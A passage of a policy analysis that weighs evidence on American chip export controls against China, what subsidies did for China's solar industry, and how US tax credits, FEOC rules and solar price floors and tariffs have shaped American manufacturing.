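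The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China, and their existing suppliers outside the United States sold more. This supports the backfire argument's claim that restricted buyers look for substitutes, but the study can't show whether the substitutes were as good. The $130 billion is the fall in the suppliers' market value, not lost sales. The share-price data end in 2022, too early to cover most of the AI chip controls, and the study doesn't estimate the controls' effect on American security.

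Falling share prices need not mean less innovation. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in the suppliers' capital spending. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that a 2024 CSIS study of 30 firms found no harm to innovation.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies a similar method to patents, comparing technology fields that American restrictions covered with fields they did not. American applications for patents in China fell by 12 to 40% in the restricted fields, while applications there by Chinese and other foreign inventors did not fall significantly. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, which the study attributes to their shrinking prospects in the American market. These results suggest that less American technology was flowing into China, but a company that can't sell a product there also has less reason to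 patent it there. The restrictions also cover much more than chips.

For open models, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often programmers copied projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American policy dates. It compares projects related to language models with others and infers where programmers live from the time of day they work. This is a loose guide to location because Singapore and China share a time zone. A bigger problem is that ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released R1 about seven weeks after those of December 2024, so a surge of interest could easily have come from the models rather than the controls.

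None of these studies estimates how many chips China would have made without the controls, or how good its models would have been.

### Lost sales and mineral controls

Nvidia's lost sales have been large in dollars but small compared with its growth. In the quarter to July 2025, its sales of the H20 fell by $4 billion, but its revenue from data centre computing was still 50% higher than a year earlier, at $33.8 billion. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, models a future in which chipmakers lose access to the Chinese market and have less to spend on research. Huang makes a similar argument about research funding. Both concerns would matter more if demand elsewhere weakened and Nvidia had chips to spare.

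China has also retaliated by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, the month BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It introduced controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them that October, adding industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The rare earth controls were part of a wider trade dispute, so the chip controls don't fully explain them.

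Most of this pressure is on hold. After Presidents Trump and Xi met, China paused the October 2025 measures for a year, and has since extended the pause to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It has also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27 (王, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate ban on supplying American military users remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

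China's threat to restrict mineral exports seems to have worked at least once. BIS suspended its extra restrictions on the affiliates of listed companies at about the time that China paused its rare earth controls. China did not respond to BIS's remote access rule by restricting gallium, and it renewed the suspension of its gallium controls on November 24, eight days after the rule's release. But it extended both the gallium and rare earth pauses by only two months, so it could still reimpose the controls later.

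### Slower now and faster later

Tencent's managers expect the controls to slow Chinese AI and speed up Chinese chipmaking. Lau said training would suffer in the short run, but China's supply chain would catch up and all Chinese companies would probably end up using Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Chinese chips can already run Tencent's more efficient models well.

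An example with invented numbers shows how timing matters. If the United States sold freely, China might import two million H100e a year and make another million, with its own output growing by 25% a year. Under controls it would import nothing, but its output might grow by 50% a year because Chinese chipmakers would have the market to themselves.

| Year | Added that year, free sales (million H100e) | Added that year, controls (million H100e) | Total so far, free sales (million H100e) | Total so far, controls (million H100e) |
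|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 13.2 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

After three years under the controls, China has added only half as much compute as it would have without them. In the fifth year it begins to add more each year than it would have without the controls, and in the seventh its total becomes larger too. An American official who thinks the next three years will decide the contest would therefore call the policy a success, while one who is planning for 2035 would call it a mistake.

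Equipment controls delay the crossover. If they held the growth of Chinese output to 35% a year, China's total would not overtake until the tenth year. Imports would also probably not stay at two million H100e as Nvidia's chips improved. If imports grew by 50% a year too, China would never have more compute under the controls than without them.

The backfire argument therefore holds only if the controls speed up Chinese production by a lot, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill because it lacks enough memory. Extra customers can pay for new memory factories, but those factories also need equipment that the United States is trying to keep out of China.

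## What Chinese subsidies did for solar, and whether chips can follow

China came from behind to dominate solar panel manufacturing. In 2005 manufacturers based in countries such as Germany, Japan and the United States had 80% of the world market. By 2023 they had less than 10%, according to the OECD. Subsidies may explain about half of the Chinese industry's rise. They worked partly because Chinese firms could buy the machines they needed and got better at using them as they made more panels. China's makers of advanced chips also have plenty of state money, but they can't freely buy the machines they need.

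### China's share of each step

The IEA expects China to lose some ground by 2030 if governments keep to their current policies, though it would still dominate every step. The table sets the agency's figures beside production data from China's solar industry association, which CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reproduces:

| Step | Share of output, 2024 (industry association) | Share of supply, 2024 (IEA) | Share of supply, 2030 (IEA) |
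|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Polysilicon | 93% | 90% | over 80% |
| Wafers | 97% | 90% | over 80% |
| Cells | 92% | – | – |
| Modules | 86% | 80% | over 70% |

These shares refer to production in China. Chinese companies have a larger share of the module market, more than 90% of shipments in 2023, because they also own factories in countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia.

China's share of module production has begun to fall. Association figures in TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* show that Chinese factories made 574.5 gigawatts of modules in 2025, 8.4% less than in 2024. That was 83% of world output, down from 86%. Factories elsewhere increased their capacity by nearly half, to about 341 gigawatts, but made only 119 gigawatts of modules, or 35% of capacity. Chinese factories ran at 53%. Counting new factories abroad therefore exaggerates how quickly other countries are replacing Chinese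 supply.

About half of the battery cells the European Union needed in 2025 were imported from China. Western wind manufacturers are recovering from losses in 2022 and 2023, while falling prices are reducing their Chinese rivals' profits.

### How China built the lead

Until the 2009 financial crisis, solar manufacturing in China was mainly an export business supported by local governments rather than part of a national plan, according to *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* from IGCC, a University of California research institute. City officials' promotions depended partly on local economic growth, so they offered solar firms tax breaks, discounted land, cheap loans and cash.

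Early demand came from foreign buyers. In 2009 and 2010 Chinese manufacturers borrowed heavily, expanded and exported 90% of their output, much of it to European countries that subsidised solar installation. Those subsidies shrank after the euro crisis began, and in 2012 the United States imposed duties. Hundreds of Chinese solar firms stopped operating, and two of the biggest, Suntech and LDK, collapsed in 2013. The Chinese government then rescued the industry by setting ambitious targets for installing panels in China.

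Local support also built manufacturing skill. Nahm's *Exploiting the Implementation Gap* draws on more than 100 interviews with executives at 43 Chinese wind and solar firms and concludes that central government research funding and local support for manufacturing were both critical to innovation. Beijing's innovation policy had focused too little on production.

Many solar firms clustered in a few provinces, including Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. A panel maker there could find suppliers and experienced engineers nearby, and copy its neighbours' improvements. Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues found in *Ray of Hope?* (2025) that a solar firm's output tended to be higher when other solar firms in its city or province had been patenting more, even after accounting for the firm's own patents.

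#### The learning curve

As factories make more of a product, they usually find cheaper ways to make it. On a *learning curve*, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the price by the same percentage:

price = starting price × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

The price of solar panels fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, while the world's installed capacity grew 173-fold. If installed capacity stands in for cumulative output, that is about 7.4 doublings, because 2^7.4 is roughly 173. The price ended at 9% of its starting level, so:

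learning rate = 1 − 0.09^(1/7.4) ≈ 0.28

Prices therefore fell by about 28% with each doubling. A panel that cost $1.00 would cost 72 cents after one doubling and 52 cents after two. If learning stayed entirely within each country, a competitor two doublings behind would have to charge nearly twice as much. CSIS reports that panels made in Europe, India and the United States often cost 50 to 100% more than imports, roughly the gap we would expect for a competitor one or two doublings behind. But wages, energy prices and subsidies also contribute to that gap, and knowledge does cross borders.

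The formula describes the fall in prices but is not proof that experience caused it. Prices also fall when manufacturers accept lower profits or laboratories invent better cells. The typical mass-produced Chinese cell converted 21.8% of sunlight into electricity in 2018, and its successor converted 25.4% in 2024. That is 17% more power from the same area, which would lower the cost per watt by 14% even if each cell cost the same to make.

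### Which subsidies worked

*Ray of Hope?* follows 358 Chinese cities and 1,718 solar manufacturers from 2004 to 2020. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues read local regulations and found 78 subsidies in 43 cities. Hefei, for example, offered to pay 12% of the cost of a new production line. Beijing paid people who installed panels, and Guilin gave 10,000 yuan to firms whose research centres earned a provincial certificate.

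Cities with promising solar firms may be more likely to subsidise them, so simply comparing cities with and without subsidies would mislead. The study compares subsidising cities with a mix of cities that never offered subsidies, weighted so that the two groups developed similarly before the subsidy began. This method, *synthetic difference-in-differences*, is a variant of the one Crosignani and colleagues used to study export controls.

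After a city introduced its first subsidy, its solar firms filed 64% more patents, or about 21.5 a year instead of 13.1. The effect grew gradually and lasted at least 13 years. The type of subsidy made a big difference:

| What the city subsidised | Effect on solar patents | Effect on number of solar firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Installing panels | +27% (not significant) | +3% (not significant) |
| Making panels | +139% | +46% |
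| Making panels and research | +189% | +51% |

The percentages are approximate conversions of the study's estimates. Revenue, exports and production capacity show the same pattern. Installation subsidies reduced local air pollution but probably did little for a city's own manufacturers, because residents could buy panels from elsewhere in China.

The increase in patents was about as large when the study weighted them by how often later patents cited them. This weighting matters because more patents need not mean more useful inventions, especially in China, where the standard for a patent is lower than in the United States. Production subsidies also increased the number of patents for improvements to manufacturing, as we would expect if firms were learning by making panels.

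Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also tested whether subsidies just drew firms from other cities, with no gain for the country. When a city introduced a subsidy, solar firms in neighbouring cities also filed about 45% more patents, so the spread of knowledge seems to have outweighed any loss of firms to the subsidising city.

The study estimates the national effect by removing the subsidies from a model of the Chinese economy. By this estimate, the subsidies account for 45% of the growth in solar innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and 50% of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that if lower carbon emissions are included.

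The national figures are less certain than the city comparisons because they depend on the model's assumptions. The study's conclusion that research subsidies gave the best value for money also depends on those assumptions, because no city offered research subsidies without production subsidies. The $1.65 figure excludes foreign manufacturers' losses, and the data end in 2020, before the worst of China's price war.

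### Measuring the money

*Ray of Hope?* shows when cities offered subsidies but infers how generous they were. The OECD (2026) tries to measure the amounts. Its MAGIC database, public since June 2026, covers 525 of the world's largest industrial firms in 15 sectors from 2005 to 2024. It tracks what firms receive because governments disclose so little about what they give. In 2025, 70% of World Trade Organization (WTO) members failed to file the subsidy reports that WTO rules require.

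The database counts government grants, tax concessions and *below-market borrowing*, meaning loans at lower interest than a firm's risk would command. Cheap loans are the largest part of the Chinese total and the hardest to measure. The OECD estimates them in three steps:

1. Divide the firm's interest payments by its average debt to find the rate it pays.
2. Work out what a private lender would charge by starting from a base rate, then adding a margin for the firm's credit risk and another for any government rescue that lenders expect.
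3. Multiply the difference between the two rates by the firm's debt.

Suppose a firm owes one billion yuan and pays 30 million a year in interest, a rate of 3%. If the base rate is 3% and the two margins add 1.5 points, a private lender would charge 4.5%. The subsidy is the 1.5-point difference, or 15 million yuan a year. With a base rate of 2%, the estimate would fall to 5 million, so a small change in the base rate can greatly change the estimated subsidy.

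By these estimates, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support relative to revenue as firms based in OECD countries. Solar was the most subsidised of the 15 sectors, with support worth nearly 3.2% of revenue worldwide, compared with an average of 0.9%.

#### How much market share subsidies explain

The OECD report's best-known result is that subsidies explain 59% of Chinese firms' gains in global market share, which includes sales inside China. Alice Li's news article *China rejects OECD report on industrial subsidies as ‘one-sided’* instead reports almost 60% of gains in *overseas* market share. The difference matters because Chinese firms in most sectors gained mainly at home, though in solar their foreign sales were also important. Across all firms that gained market share, Chinese or not, subsidies explain 22% of the gains.

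The 59% is a predicted gain in market share divided by the actual gain. OECD's *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (2025) estimates that an extra percentage point of subsidy, relative to revenue, raises a firm's market share by 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. The predicted gain is that effect multiplied by how much more subsidy a firm gets than its competitors. If the 59% uses the highest estimate of the effect, the lowest would explain only about 18%. The finding that subsidies increase market share is much more reliable than any particular percentage.

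The same study found that subsidies had no effect on productivity growth, or a negative one. *Ray of Hope?* found that subsidies made solar firms more productive, but it followed a young industry for over a decade and included the new firms that subsidies attracted. The OECD looked mainly at effects in the same year, among large firms in industries as mature as steel and cement. Both findings could be right if subsidies help firms most while they still have a lot to learn.

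### The Chinese objections

China's Commerce Ministry says the OECD has no consistent definition of a subsidy, departs from the WTO consensus and attributes Chinese success "solely" to state support. The last charge is wrong, because the OECD's estimate leaves 41% of the gains unexplained. The ministry would credit economies of scale, efficiency and better technology. Those advantages are real, but the solar study suggests subsidies helped create them. As for the WTO, the OECD says its results do not prejudge any legal case.

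A more detailed reply comes from the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank. *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, by Zhu and Guo, makes three main objections, about the base rate, the choice of firms and where the money went.

#### The base rate

The OECD can use China's Loan Prime Rate as its base rate for Chinese firms. Zhu and Guo say this is closer to an average lending rate than to the best rate available. In March 2026, 48.8% of new loans had interest rates below the Loan Prime Rate. Adding a margin for risk to a rate that already reflects some risk would overstate the subsidy.

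In *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, Yuankun Li (2026) of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences estimated loan subsidies for 147 large listed Chinese firms, changing only the base interest rate. Estimated subsidies were 5.65 times as large with the Loan Prime Rate as with the rate at which Chinese banks lend to one another, and 16.68 times as large as with government bond yields.

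The objection is therefore serious, but it doesn't eliminate the gap between Chinese and OECD firms. Zhu and Guo put the OECD's estimate of subsidies to Chinese firms at 2.4% of revenue, including 1.6 points from cheap loans. If Chinese firms received three to eight times as much as OECD firms, relative to revenue, the OECD firms received 0.3% to 0.8%. Dividing the Chinese loan subsidies by 5.65 lowers the Chinese total to about 1.1%, which is still 1.4 to 3.6 times the OECD firms' share. Li cautions that the OECD's full estimate would not necessarily fall by the same multiple.

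The OECD database also does not yet count state investment in shares on generous terms, or cheap land and energy. Land discounts were one of the main ways cities attracted solar firms, so leaving them out could offset part of any exaggeration in the loan figures. Many Chinese companies have stopped itemising their grants, which makes new estimates harder to check.

#### The choice of firms and the years

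Zhu and Guo also object that the OECD covers only 147 Chinese firms, while they examine more than 5,300 listed ones. But the number of firms is a poor measure of coverage. The 482 firms in an earlier version of the OECD database accounted for at least two-thirds of world sales or capacity in each of its sectors. Zhu and Guo's larger sample includes builders and power companies that have little to do with exports of solar panels or chips.

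In the Chinese data, about two-thirds of subsidies go to older industries, and subsidies have fallen since 2022, but they are larger relative to profits in the newer industries. The data also begin in 2018, long after China had become the main producer of solar panels, so they are stronger evidence that Chinese firms need less help now than they are that firms never needed it. Zhu and Guo accept that some firms relied on subsidies in their early years.

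Their figures for 16 listed solar firms are more persuasive. Between 2024 and 2025, the firms' combined losses grew from 28.7 billion yuan to 35.5 billion, while their subsidies fell from 6.7 billion to 4.9 billion. At least in grants, the government was not spending more to keep them in business.

### The price of winning

In 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral, and local governments responded with another round of land, tax and loan incentives for solar manufacturers. By 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many modules as were being installed. Chinese officials call the resulting competition "involution", avoiding the more sensitive word "overcapacity".

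Module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. Polysilicon dropped from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000 in 2023, then by a further 40%. Some manufacturers sold modules below the cost of production. The IEA estimates that the ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024. That year China's top five cut their workforces by more than 30%, and over 40 smaller firms went bankrupt, were sold or left the industry.

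Foreign manufacturers suffered too. Norwegian Crystals, which made silicon ingots, went bankrupt in 2023. The Swiss company Meyer Burger closed its main German factory in 2024, moved its focus to the United States and filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Buyers got cheap panels, but these companies' problems weaken the argument that a glut hurts only China and benefits everyone else.

Beijing has tried to reduce the surplus in several ways:

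- In August 2025 the industry ministry listed 41 polysilicon companies for strict inspections of their energy use.
- In December 2025 large producers and the industry association set up a company with three billion yuan of capital. The original plan was to buy and close about a third of the industry's inefficient polysilicon capacity.
- In late 2025 regulators threatened firms that infringe patents with export bans and exclusion from state utilities' purchases.
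- In 2026 the industry association said it expected compulsory quality standards, which would make it harder to compete on price alone.

These measures have had a modest effect so far. China's module capacity fell by 5.8% in 2025 but was still 1,089 gigawatts, nearly twice what the country produced. The company set up to close polysilicon plants has capital equal to less than a tenth of what the 16 listed solar firms lost in 2025. Demand has also weakened, with Chinese installations down by about two-thirds in the first half of 2026. TCL Solar, a large manufacturer, still expected to lose at least 3.6 billion yuan in those six months, though that would be 13 to 20% less than a year earlier.

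Factories are hard to close because cities want the jobs and tax revenue, which is also why the factories were easy to open. If a mayor lets the local plant shut, the city loses both, while plants in other cities benefit from higher prices.

### The Big Fund

In chips, the central government has taken a more direct role. Its main instrument is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or *Big Fund*, which buys shares in chip companies. Its three phases add up to about 687 billion yuan, or $95 billion at the 2024 exchange rate. The amounts come from China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*:

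| Phase | Year | Size (billion yuan) | What it was doing in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| I | 2014 | 139 | Selling its investments |
| II | 2019 | 204 | Investing and selling |
| III | 2024 | 344 | Investing in technologies that foreign governments could cut off |

The third phase has 19 investors, led by the Finance Ministry with 17% and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank with 10%, according to Pan, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*.

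The fund's record is mixed. Phase I backed SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory. Fortune (2024) also describes notable failures and corruption scandals. Investigations since July 2022 have brought down several executives, including the fund's former general manager, who was still awaiting trial in 2026.

SMIC has become less dependent on grants, as a government would hope of a maturing company. By Zhu and Guo's figures, its subsidies fell from nearly 5% of revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025. But these figures exclude investment by the Big Fund, which became SMIC's third-largest shareholder in June 2026 (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). American controls also sent customers to SMIC who might otherwise have used TSMC, so its growth doesn't clearly show what the fund achieved.

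The OECD estimates that subsidies to Chinese chip companies reached nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a worldwide industry average of just over 2%. The Chinese figure is about three times solar's long-run average of 3.2%, even without counting the Big Fund's shareholdings. Chinese chips are not as far along as this level of support would suggest, so subsidies alone do not seem to be enough to build an industry.

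### Why chips are harder

The biggest difference between solar and chips is access to equipment. Early Chinese solar manufacturers could buy production machines from Europe and the United States and learn by running them. Export restrictions prevent SMIC from buying the best lithography machines, even with subsidies, and Washington has pressed the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan to tighten their own restrictions, according to Fortune (2024).

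This also slows learning. A solar firm with a new production line could make millions of cells and adjust the process as it went, while SMIC's slower production gives it fewer chances to improve.

A subsidised price cut will also probably win less of the market in chips than it did in solar. The OECD notes that lower prices attract more customers for interchangeable goods, such as solar panels, than for advanced semiconductors. A slightly inefficient solar panel still makes electricity, and a buyer with spare land can install a few more to make up the shortfall.

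Chinese chipmakers have a huge domestic market that foreign rivals can't fully serve, which is one advantage solar manufacturers lacked in 2009. China's solar industry nearly collapsed when foreign demand fell, but Huawei already has more orders than it can fill.

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) warn that solar's success won't necessarily carry over to other sectors. They think subsidies worked partly because solar, unlike shipbuilding, was a young industry with a lot left to learn. Chipmaking is older than the solar boom, but it keeps changing, so a firm with the right tools still has plenty to learn.

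Some parts of the chip industry resemble solar more than others. Chips made on older process nodes don't need the most restricted machines, and many compete mainly on price. Packaging, where China is already fairly strong, may also resemble solar. Local subsidies and rapid expansion could well produce low prices in these areas, and perhaps another glut. But success there would not be enough to match Nvidia.

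Before China can learn to mass-produce the most advanced chips, it has to learn to make the machines that produce them. Phase III of the Big Fund is therefore investing in chipmaking equipment and materials. DIGITIMES lists a September 2025 investment in a Piotech unit that makes equipment for *hybrid bonding*, a way of joining stacked chips, and a November 2025 investment in Nantong Crystal, a materials supplier. DIGITIMES also reported in March 2026 that the Big Fund was backing a $362 million investment outside the chip industry, in the humanoid robot maker Galbot.

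Solar prices fell as manufacturers learned, but the price of Huawei's 950DT chip rose in 2026 because memory was scarce. If Chinese chip factories start to follow solar's path, their chips should get cheaper per unit of compute while output grows and the manufacturers still make a profit. If prices fall while losses mount, the chip industry would look more like solar since 2023.

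## What American subsidies, tariffs and public investment have built

Since 2022, American policy has produced many factories that assemble solar panels but very few that make the cells inside them. It has also helped bring some advanced chipmaking to Arizona, though American AI still depends on Taiwan. Private companies pay for most data centres, including those announced by presidents.

### The 45X credit

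The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 created a tax credit for making clean energy components in the United States, usually called *45X* after its section of the tax code. A factory earns the credit on each component it makes and sells, so idle capacity earns nothing. The rates differ by stage:

| Component | Credit | Approximate cents per watt of panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polysilicon | $3 per kilogram | 0.6 |
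| Wafers | $12 per square metre | 4.7 |
| Cells | 4 cents per watt | 4 |
| Modules | 7 cents per watt | 7 |
| **All four** | | **16.3** |

The wafer conversion assumes cells that turn 25.4% of sunlight into electricity, as typical Chinese cells did in 2024. The polysilicon conversion assumes that 40,000 tonnes is enough for 21 gigawatts of panels, as reported in pv magazine's *U.S. solar faces massive gap between stated capacity and real factory output*. The credit starts to shrink in 2030 and ends after 2032.

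A factory that makes one gigawatt of modules a year earns:

1,000,000,000 watts × $0.07 = $70 million

If the factory runs at half capacity, it earns $35 million in credits. American-made modules sell in the mid-to-high 20-cent range per watt, according to pv magazine, and often cost more than that to make. Suppose the factory sells modules for 27 cents per watt and makes them for 30 cents. At full output, it loses $30 million a year before the credit and makes $40 million after it.

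### What the 2025 law changed

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, kept the 45X tax credit for solar factories but cut the credits for their customers. According to *US Solar Market Insight* (Davis, Leyva Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a solar project qualifies for a credit only if it began construction before July 4, 2026, which gives it four years to finish, or is running by the end of 2027. The credit for homeowners who buy their own panels expired at the end of 2025.

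Developers hurried to start construction in time. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), from the American solar industry's trade association, estimates that 216 to 240 gigawatts of projects met the deadline, equal to about five years of installations. American module factories therefore have customers until about 2030. After that, their customers' credits will be running out just as 45X begins to shrink.

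The law also added the *foreign entity of concern* (FEOC) rules, which deny credits to projects and factories with certain ties to China and a few other states. One test looks at who owns or controls the company claiming the credit. Another looks at where its inputs come from:

ratio = (total direct costs − costs of inputs from prohibited companies) ÷ total direct costs

To get a tax credit of seven cents per watt, a solar factory must spend at least 50% of the direct costs of the modules it sells in 2026 with suppliers that are not prohibited. The minimum rises to 60% in 2027 and reaches 85% after 2029. If a module has direct costs of 20 cents per watt and nine of those cents go to prohibited Chinese suppliers, the qualifying share is 55%. The factory gets the credit in 2026 but loses it in 2027 unless it changes suppliers.

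The Treasury published its first real guidance in February 2026. It lets module makers and developers use standard cost tables instead of tracing every part, but makers of polysilicon, wafers and cells must calculate their own costs. Davis and colleagues complain that the guidance did not settle the hardest question, which is how much Chinese involvement counts as control. SEIA said in its third-quarter report that the definitions were still incomplete.

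SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q2 2026* (2026) says that the FEOC rules have forced many manufacturers with Chinese ties to reorganise under American ownership, and that uncertainty about the rules has held back new plants. The rules also affect what the factories make. According to pv magazine, many American cell lines have stayed with the older PERC design because TOPCon, the most efficient mainstream design, involves Chinese intellectual property. The rules therefore make it harder for factories to use the suppliers and technology that would let them expand quickly, which the 45X tax credit pays them to do.

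### Tariffs and a price floor

The United States imposes solar tariffs under several laws, and importers can owe more than one tariff at once. It has taxed Chinese cells and panels since 2012 and has since extended duties to the South-East Asian countries where Chinese companies built factories. In spring 2026 the Commerce Department also announced high preliminary duties on India, Indonesia and Laos. Those three countries, together with Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, supplied 78% of American cell imports in 2025, according to SEIA.

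Some tariffs ended in February 2026. The Supreme Court struck down the president's emergency tariffs on February 20, and a separate tariff on solar cells and modules from Trump's first term expired that month. In the second quarter, module prices for homes and businesses were 37 cents per watt, 16% lower than a year earlier, and SEIA links the fall to the court's decision. Prices for large solar farms, which were switching to more expensive American modules, fell by only 2%, to 33 cents.

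That relief may be short. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security, and the administration used it to investigate polysilicon. The outcome is in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026), a proclamation that Trump signed on August 6 and that took effect on December 4. It has three parts:

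- Minimum import prices of $21 per kilogram for polysilicon, $100 per kilogram for ingots and wafers, 22 cents per watt for cells and 38 cents per watt for modules.
- A 15% tariff on everything in that list except raw polysilicon.
- Exemptions for companies that agree to build American polysilicon, ingot, wafer or cell plants and start construction by January 20, 2029. They can import equipment and a set volume of solar goods free of these duties while they build.

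An importer who buys below the minimum price pays the difference as a duty. For a module with the right paperwork, the cost before any other tariffs is:

cost = $0.38 + 15% of the invoice price

After duties, a module invoiced at 25 cents costs 41.75 cents, and one invoiced at 15 cents costs 40.25 cents. A foreign manufacturer that undercuts its rival by ten cents therefore keeps an advantage of only 1.5 cents, so the policy nearly eliminates price competition among cheap imports. If the importer lacks documents showing that the first independent sale in the United States will be at or above the minimum price, it owes the whole 38 cents, and the 25-cent module costs almost 67 cents. False paperwork can lead to a permanent import ban. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says the ordinary percentage duties on Chinese goods could exceed 65% by themselves.

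On the day the duties began, Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026) reported that new module orders were clustering at 40 cents per watt or more. It estimated that the modules for a typical ten-kilowatt rooftop system would cost $1,870 more. That figure seems to apply the 15% tariff to the 38-cent minimum price. If the tariff were applied to a 25-cent invoice price instead, the increase would be $1,675.

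#### A module factory under the price floor

The price floor could be worth more to some manufacturers than 45X. If the price of modules rose from 27 to 40 cents, the one-gigawatt factory above would take in an extra $130 million a year, nearly twice its tax credit. But most American factories import their cells, and those now have a minimum price too. If the factory used to pay ten cents per watt for cells, it would now pay 23.5:

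| Factory making 1 GW a year ($ million) | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Module sales | 270 | 400 |
| Imported cells | −100 | −235 |
| Other costs | −200 | −200 |
| 45X credit | 70 | 70 |
| **Profit** | **40** | **35** |

The cell price and the other costs are invented, but the example shows why a factory that only assembles modules may gain nothing. A company that makes its own cells in the United States would keep much more of the higher price. This fits SEIA's view that the policy favours companies that own the whole supply chain. Module makers therefore have a reason to build cell plants, but those plants would need wafers, which are just as scarce.

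#### Solar duties in the name of chips

The White House presents the policy mainly as protection for chipmaking, which also starts from polysilicon. Only 2.4% of the world's polysilicon is pure enough for chips. According to the proclamation, American producers therefore need to sell solar-grade polysilicon in volume to keep their costs down, and without those sales the country could lose its chip-grade supply too. The American share of polysilicon capacity fell from 50% in 2005 to less than 2% in 2024. Yet the only finished goods the policy taxes are solar products, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* (2026).

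The argument about volume is reasonable for a plant that makes both grades, but taxing solar panels is an expensive way to act on it. If large buyers pay 40 cents per watt instead of 33, the 44 gigawatts that the industry expects to install each year would cost about $3.1 billion more. A direct payment of $10 per kilogram on all 40,000 tonnes of American solar polysilicon would cost $400 million, but it wouldn't create the cell and wafer factories that the White House also wants.

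### Panels without cells

American solar module capacity rose from 42.5 to 65.5 gigawatts during 2025, according to Davis and colleagues, and stood at about 66 in mid-2026. Other counts are higher. TaiyangNews' *SEIA* (2026) gives 70 gigawatts for June, and the Solar Energy Industries Association's dashboard lists 74.1, which the association says is 170% of expected demand in 2026.

All of these are nameplate figures. In 2025 American factories made roughly 30 gigawatts of modules, equal to about 70% of the 43.2 gigawatts installed. That was 56% of their average capacity over the year, close to the 53% for Chinese factories. The reasons probably differ, since Chinese factories had too few orders, while many American ones were new and still increasing production.

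Capacity is much smaller at the earlier stages. The figures for polysilicon, wafers and cells come from pv magazine:

| Stage | American capacity (GW) | Share of 2025 installations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polysilicon | 21 | 49% |
| Wafers | 5.3 | 12% |
| Cells | 3 | 7% |
| Modules | 66 | 153% |

The gap in cells is a little less serious than it looks, because First Solar, a large American manufacturer, makes thin-film panels that don't use separate cells. All other panel makers depend on imported cells, and as duties spread across Asia, they have started to look for suppliers in Turkey, Morocco and Kenya.

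TaiyangNews reports 25 gigawatts of cell capacity under construction, and companies hope to have 20.5 gigawatts by 2027. A new line takes 18 to 24 months from equipment order to commercial output, so only plants that had ordered their machines by about the end of 2025 are likely to meet that date.

Companies have announced $43.1 billion in manufacturing projects since 2022, but only $14.5 billion of that is in factories that are operating. Another $22.2 billion is under construction and $6.4 billion is planned. The Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA) now lists $47.6 billion as "invested", along with 74,130 "potential" manufacturing jobs, a figure that does not measure current employment.

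#### Whether the tariffs or the credit did it

The United States had tariffs on Chinese solar panels for ten years before the 45X tax credit was introduced. At the end of that decade, by SEIA's count, it had seven gigawatts of module capacity and made no ingots, wafers or cells. Four years after the credit was introduced, it had nine or ten times as much module capacity and had restarted production of ingots, wafers and cells.

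That is fairly strong evidence that tariffs alone were not enough, but it doesn't show that the credit would have worked without them. Tariffs also rose after 2022, and customs officers began detaining panels suspected of containing materials made with forced labour in Xinjiang. A new factory might well have failed if cheap imports had been free to undercut it, as they undercut European manufacturers.

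### Who pays for American panels

Domestic production grew by 40 percentage points as a share of American demand for solar modules between 2023 and 2025, and the IEA attributes much of this growth to higher tariffs and duties. Tariffs and more expensive production also raised the average cost of equipment, counting both imported and American-made products, but the agency estimates that tax credits and shifting trade patterns offset about half of the increase.

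Part of that offset is a real saving, as when importers find a cheaper country to buy from. The rest shifts the cost from panel buyers to taxpayers. If all of the roughly 30 gigawatts of modules made in 2025 earned the credit, the module portion alone cost the Treasury about $2.1 billion.

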